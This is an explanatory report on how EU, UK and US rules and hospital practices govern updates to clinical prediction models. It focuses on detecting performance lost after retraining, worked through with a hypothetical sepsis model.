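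A safety measure can also work in tests before release but make little difference in practice. TORTUS, a tool that writes clinical notes from conversations, had a safeguard against attempts to manipulate it. The safeguard clearly reduced unwanted output in a virtual test but had no significant effect when the developers ran it in the background of real clinical work, because users weren't trying to manipulate the tool. The MHRA therefore recommends that manufacturers plan monitoring before release and use it to check the assumptions behind earlier tests.

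The agency also recommends thresholds that are both clinically meaningful and statistically detectable, but these aims can conflict. At a large hospital, a one-point fall in sensitivity may be detectable but make little practical difference, while at a small hospital the manufacturer may have to investigate a dangerous fall before it has statistical proof.

### The National Commission's recommendations

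The UK government set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new regulatory framework. At a meeting in March 2026, its members asked what performance data regulators would see under a change plan and agreed on the need to consider how to build surveillance into such plans, according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026).

The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to HTN, the Commission concluded that current rules don't easily allow the timely updates that models need to stay safe. It wants the MHRA to provide a way to authorise changes in advance and a staged route to market, in which selected hospitals use a product while the manufacturer collects more evidence. It also recommends more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report degradation, and fines for those that break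 the law.

On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). Acceptance doesn't change manufacturers' legal duties, which will depend on later legislation and guidance. On the same day MHRA invited applications for the Airlock's third phase, which will focus on surveillance and on managing devices safely throughout their life (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). The programme has £1.2 million a year in funding until 2029 (MHRA, *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare*, 2026).

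### The sepsis update under both systems

Suppose the company in the previous section also sells its sepsis model in Europe. Its update raises overall sensitivity from 80% to 81.5% and cuts false alarms by a sixth, but sensitivity at the small rural hospital falls from 80% to 68%.

| | EU, December 2026 | EU, from August 2028 | Great Britain, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an outside body review the update before release? | Class III: yes. Class IIb: only if it involves a substantial change to the certified quality system or device range | As now, plus an AI Act assessment if the change is a substantial modification | Class IIa or above: if the change is significant. Class I: no |
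| Can a plan agreed in advance replace the review? | No | Only the AI Act assessment | Only if the draft provisions have become law |
| Must the company show that rural patients are no worse off? | Not explicitly | Not explicitly, but it must document accuracy for specific groups | Not explicitly |

If the model is in class III in the EU, the company must send the update to its notified body for review. The overall figures show better sensitivity and fewer false alarms, but an assessor who asks for results by hospital will see the 12-point loss and can refuse approval. If the model is in class IIb, the company may be able to release the update without this review.

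From August 2028, the company could also include yearly retraining in its original AI Act documentation. This update would pass if the agreed limits covered only average sensitivity and false alarms, but if they covered small hospitals separately, it would fail and the company couldn't release it as a planned change. The rules on group accuracy would give the notified body a stronger reason to ask for the separate limits at the start.

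In Great Britain, the company would first have to decide whether the change was significant. The model's intended purpose is the same and its average results are better, so the company might decide that the change was not significant. The Airlock's work suggests that an Approved Body should also consider the effect on particular groups, but there is no settled test for this. If the model were in class I, the company alone would decide.

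In all these cases, the company would have to monitor for lost performance after release. If the rural hospital has 50 sepsis cases a year, the update would cause about six more of them to be missed. The company's next safety report could still accurately show an overall improvement. The 15-day deadline for reporting a serious incident would not begin until someone told the company about a missed patient or the company examined that hospital's results separately.

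## Which rules apply to hospitals that run, adjust or build models?

Device law mostly governs the companies that sell prediction models. A hospital that installs an update, changes an alert threshold or trains its own model also comes under other rules, many of which don't mention updates. US federal rules don't explicitly require a hospital to compare a new version with the old one. In the EU, a hospital that changes a model enough can take on the manufacturer's duties. The most direct requirement is in England, where hospitals must reassess the clinical risks whenever they change or update their health software.

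### Where device law stops

A hospital can change how a sepsis model affects patients without a vendor update, most simply by moving the alert threshold. Epic lets each health system choose the threshold, so changing it would normally count as using the product rather than altering it. However, a badly chosen threshold can do as much harm as a bad update.

Training a model locally makes it harder to say who made it. Epic designed its second sepsis model, but Mass General Brigham trained the model on its own patients' data. If retraining made the model worse at one small hospital, Epic might never find out.

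Some hospitals build models from scratch. US device rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. That exemption fits a doctor who writes a program for one clinic better than a health system that runs a model in dozens of hospitals. Some decision support software doesn't legally count as a device, so the FDA has no authority over its updates, whoever makes them.

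### US certification rules and the end of the model card

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for health record software. Developers join voluntarily, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, so ONC's requirements for developers affect nearly every hospital.

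Since January 2025, a 2024 rule known as HTI-1 has required developers of certified software to give hospitals 31 pieces of information, often called a model card, about each predictive model they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary, lists among them who built and paid for the model, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the models' risks, and keep both the card and their risk management up to date.

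The parts of the card directly relevant to forgetting cover how the developer monitors the model over time, how well it works on local data, and how often the developer updates it. But the rule let developers state that some of this information, including the local results and the update schedule, was unavailable. A hospital could therefore read the card after an update and learn nothing about the update's effect on its own patients.

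The duty to fill in the card covered only "supplied" models, which ONC (2024) defines as those the software developer wrote or explicitly offered to its customers. For a model that a hospital built itself, the software had to provide a place to record the same information, but the hospital didn't have to use it.

These requirements are about to end. ONC published a further rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to the Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*. HTI-1 applies until then. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14 and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC kept a reduced version of the decision support criterion, without the model card and the risk management duties for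 predictive models. Vendors will also no longer have to review and update this information regularly, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole, not just the part about the cards, to save $1.55 billion.

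Most of the public comments on the card opposed its removal. Some commenters pointed out that its main readers were always the hospital teams that choose, buy and oversee software, not bedside clinicians. This objection is particularly strong for updates, because a committee could compare the cards from before and after an update and ask the vendor about any difference, though a nurse can't do much with a table of validation results. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter to ONC about the proposal.

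Leaving safety to the FDA also does nothing to make models outside its authority safer. Some information about these models will probably remain available, because decision support is exempt from device law only if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. But a developer can explain why a patient got a high score without disclosing how the last update affected patients at small hospitals.

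Nonalgorithmic goes further and argues that no federal rule now requires developers to keep monitoring a deployed model. That claim is too broad, since manufacturers of authorised devices must still report adverse events, and some have committed to monitoring in their change plans. It is more accurate for predictive models that aren't devices.

### The US anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal funding, which includes nearly all US hospitals. A 2024 regulation applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, according to the law firm McDermott's guide, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. The regulation therefore covers a sepsis model even if it is not a medical device or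 the hospital built it itself.

The regulation bars hospitals from using these tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Hospitals also have "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics. For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. These two duties have applied since May 2025.

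Epic's second sepsis model uses age as an input, so a hospital should identify it under the second part. An X-ray model that receives only the image may have no such input. If it has none, the general prohibition still applies, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for the problem.

The rule doesn't require a particular test, and McDermott notes that the regulator, HHS's Office for Civil Rights, doesn't specify how often hospitals must reassess a tool. But the duty is ongoing, so a hospital that checked its sepsis model in 2025 would have a weak defence if it didn't recheck the model after a complete retraining in 2026.

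The Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule case by case and considers each hospital's resources and the tool's complexity, according to Privacy + Security Academy's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools Including AI* (2024). The office can also consider whether the hospital customised the tool, what the developer disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. Without model cards, hospitals may have less information from developers, but their duty stays the same.

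Complying with Section 1557 would reveal only some cases of forgetting. In the invented update from earlier sections, sensitivity at a small rural hospital falls from 80% to 68%. Living in a rural area isn't a protected characteristic, so the hospital could comply with the rule without comparing results by site. A check by age might reveal part of the loss if the rural patients were older than average, but otherwise it could show nothing unusual.

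### Joint Commission guidance and certification

The Joint Commission is a private organisation that accredits hospitals, and Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal health and safety conditions. On 17 September 2025, the Commission issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The guidance is meant to help hospitals deploy, govern and monitor AI tools, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*.

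The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance isn't binding, so a hospital can't lose its accreditation simply for ignoring it. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, list governance, data security, assessing risk and bias, and reporting safety events among its themes. Safety reports could help detect forgetting if they recorded the model version, because a vendor might then notice that several hospitals had reported missed cases since the same update.

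In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, based on the guidance. Hospitals don't need Joint Commission accreditation to apply. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the standards cover five areas, including monitoring and validating performance, but that the programme doesn't certify individual products. A certified hospital may have a good process for reviewing updates, but its certificate doesn't show that the current version of its sepsis model works at every site.

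CHAI has published playbooks to help hospitals prepare. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), the playbooks cover managing a tool throughout its life and overseeing outside vendors, the two subjects most relevant to updates.

| | Status in December 2026 | Who must follow it | What it requires when a model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 model cards | Federal rule, ending on 28 December | Developers with certified software | An up-to-date card |
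| Section 1557 | Federal law | Hospitals with federal funding | Reasonable efforts against discrimination, on no set schedule |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary | Nobody | Nothing binding |
| Responsible Use of AI certification | Voluntary | Organisations that want the certificate | A monitoring process, with no approval of individual models |

### A European hospital as a deployer

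Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that uses an AI system under its own authority is a deployer. If the system is high-risk, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data the hospital controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties will apply to emergency triage systems from December 2027 and to most AI medical devices from August 2028, the same dates as for manufacturers.

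If a hospital has reason to believe that using the system as instructed could endanger health, it must inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay and suspend the system's use. This is the most useful duty for a hospital with a bad update, because staff wouldn't need proof that the update caused the problem. However, 15 extra missed cases spread over a year might not be enough to make them suspect a risk.

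The monitoring duty is weak because the hospital monitors according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions cover only the overall number of alerts, the hospital can follow them exactly and still miss a loss of performance in one patient group. The minimum period for keeping logs, six months, is also short for a small hospital. A site with 50 sepsis cases a year would log about 25 in that time, which gives a confidence interval of roughly plus or minus 16 percentage points around a sensitivity of 80%. A hospital that wants to compare model versions should keep its logs for longer.

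Before a public hospital first uses an emergency triage system, it must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, including who might be harmed and what staff would do about it. The hospital must revise the assessment when it goes out of date, which could happen if an update changed how the system ranked a group of patients.

### When a European hospital becomes responsible for the model

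A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it makes a substantial modification to the system, puts its own name on it, or changes the purpose of a lower-risk system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Moving a threshold within the range in the instructions shouldn't count as a substantial modification. Retraining a vendor's sepsis model on the hospital's own patients could count as one if the vendor hadn't planned for it and the change affected compliance with the Act. The hospital would then need technical documentation, risk management and a new conformity assessment. If the vendor had included local training in the original assessment, as a vendor could for a model like Epic's, the hospital could remain a deployer.

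A similar rule in the Medical Device Regulation already applies. Anyone who modifies a device on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital therefore can't wait until 2028 to ask whether retraining a model makes it a manufacturer.

Hospitals that build their own devices get an exemption from most of the regulation, provided they meet the general safety and performance requirements and several further conditions:

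- The hospital uses the device only within its own institution and doesn't transfer it to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under a suitable quality management system.
- It documents why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It keeps detailed records of the design and performance, and publishes a declaration about the device.
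- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.

Hospitals may not make in-house devices on an industrial scale, and national authorities can ask them for information about these devices. An in-house model appears to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices because no notified body assesses it, although a triage model could still come under the Act's separate rules for triage.

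Under these conditions, a university hospital can retrain its own sepsis model without an outside review, but it can't pass the model to a rural hospital that is a separate legal entity. If a vendor later releases an equivalent product that works as well, the university hospital may lose its justification for keeping its own. The hospital must review clinical experience with the model, but the regulation doesn't specifically require it to compare versions, so a careful hospital would write that comparison into its quality system.

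### Clinical safety standards in England

England has two safety standards for health software, with legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy and use the software. They apply whether or not the software is a medical device, so they cover some software that device law does not. A hospital that builds its own model has to meet both.

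Each standard requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. Under this officer's supervision, staff compile a hazard log of the ways the software could harm patients, estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and decide how to reduce the risk. They then write a safety case report setting out the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

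Both organisations must apply the same process to modifications and updates. For a retrained sepsis model, the manufacturer might add the hazard that the new version misses patients the old one would have flagged. It could reduce this risk with a regression test that has separate limits for each type of hospital. The hospital would then consider its own circumstances. It might reject an update that the manufacturer judged acceptable in its safety case because, for example, it has no doctor on the ward at night and a missed alert could be more dangerous there.

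A hospital that changes its own threshold alters a deployed system, even if the manufacturer issues no new document. The clinical safety officer should review the change under DCB0160.

The standards describe how organisations should manage risk but don't set a minimum sensitivity or require a particular test. They also rely on someone identifying each hazard. In conventional software, a developer can often identify which functions a change might affect, but retraining a model can change any patient's score. An analysis that covers only the feature the manufacturer meant to improve could therefore miss the most serious risk. One remedy is to make the loss of earlier abilities a permanent entry in the hazard log and review it at every update.

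### Who approves an update, and who can switch the model off

Laws and standards leave most of the practical decisions to the hospital. Duke Health, in North Carolina, has had a formal oversight process for prediction models since January 2021. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) reported that the process was managing 52 models. Models move from development to silent evaluation, then to a test of their effectiveness in care, and then to general use, with a review before each step.

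The same stages would suit an important update. A committee could send a retrained model back to silent evaluation while the old version kept running, and ask for results from every site before approving it. A small threshold change might need only a test on stored records. Sending every minor change through all four stages would take a lot of staff time and could delay a useful correction.

At Stanford, the monitoring plan for each model specifies who must respond to a problem and how. This matters most when a model has to be switched off. A committee that meets once a month can approve updates, but it can't respond in time to a dangerous fault that appears between meetings. The plan could authorize a senior clinician on call to suspend alerts, name an IT worker who can turn them off, and let the committee decide whether to restart them.

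Feng and colleagues add that the staff responsible for models should keep up with changes elsewhere in the hospital, joining the relevant mailing lists if necessary. They could then learn of a new treatment guideline or policy before it affected a model's performance. This would also help with software updates, since the people who install a new version may not be the ones who evaluate the model.

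Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. These records would show whether an update had produced more false alarms, but not whether it had missed patients. The committee would still need results based on patient outcomes, including a list of patients that the old version flagged and the new one didn't.

### Contract terms for vendor updates

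With the federal model card disappearing, Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals require the same 31 pieces of information in their purchase agreements, and again with every update. This would preserve much of what HTI-1 provided. But since the card could omit local results, a hospital that wants to detect forgetting should also ask for:

- notice of every change to the model's parameters, inputs, data processing or default threshold, including changes the vendor considers minor
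- results for the old and new versions on the same patients, broken down by type of hospital and patient group
- access to the new version in a test system, where the hospital can run it on stored records
- a period in which both versions run, and the right to return to the old one
- a version number with every score, and a prompt warning if another customer finds a fault.

The first term matters because a promise to announce only "material" changes lets the vendor decide what is material.

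Hospitals need access to a test system even when the notice period is long. With 60 days' notice, a hospital with 600 sepsis cases a year could try the new version silently on about 99 of them, but one with 50 cases a year could try it on only about eight. The smaller hospital would learn far more by running both versions on several years of stored records.

Vendors have reasons to resist some of these terms, since supporting old versions costs money and a security fault may need fixing immediately. The contract could allow emergency fixes without the usual notice, as long as the vendor explains them promptly and the hospital can test the model afterwards. A rural hospital may have little power to negotiate these terms on its own, so it may do better by buying through a larger health system or a purchasing group.

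### Hospitals without the staff

A good contract helps little if nobody at the hospital can run the tests. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their record software. Among hospitals that used models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data, but only 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to do these checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or developed their own models.

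The survey recorded whether hospitals had evaluated their models, but not whether they repeated the evaluation after an update, and it didn't measure staffing directly. Still, the pattern is consistent with local evaluation depending on money and technical skill, and it fits the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's view that most health systems lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring.

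Under Section 1557, what counts as reasonable depends partly on these limits. That is fair to small hospitals, but the law may then require the least checking where a general-purpose update is most likely to fit the patients badly. ONC's decision adds to the problem, because even a hospital with no data scientist could have read a model card.

A large health system could help a small hospital by running both versions of a model on the small hospital's records, or by giving it a program to run on its own computers. The small hospital would need only enough staff to prepare the records and review the patients on whom the versions disagreed. In the rural example from the section on testing, the staff would review 18 patients with sepsis.
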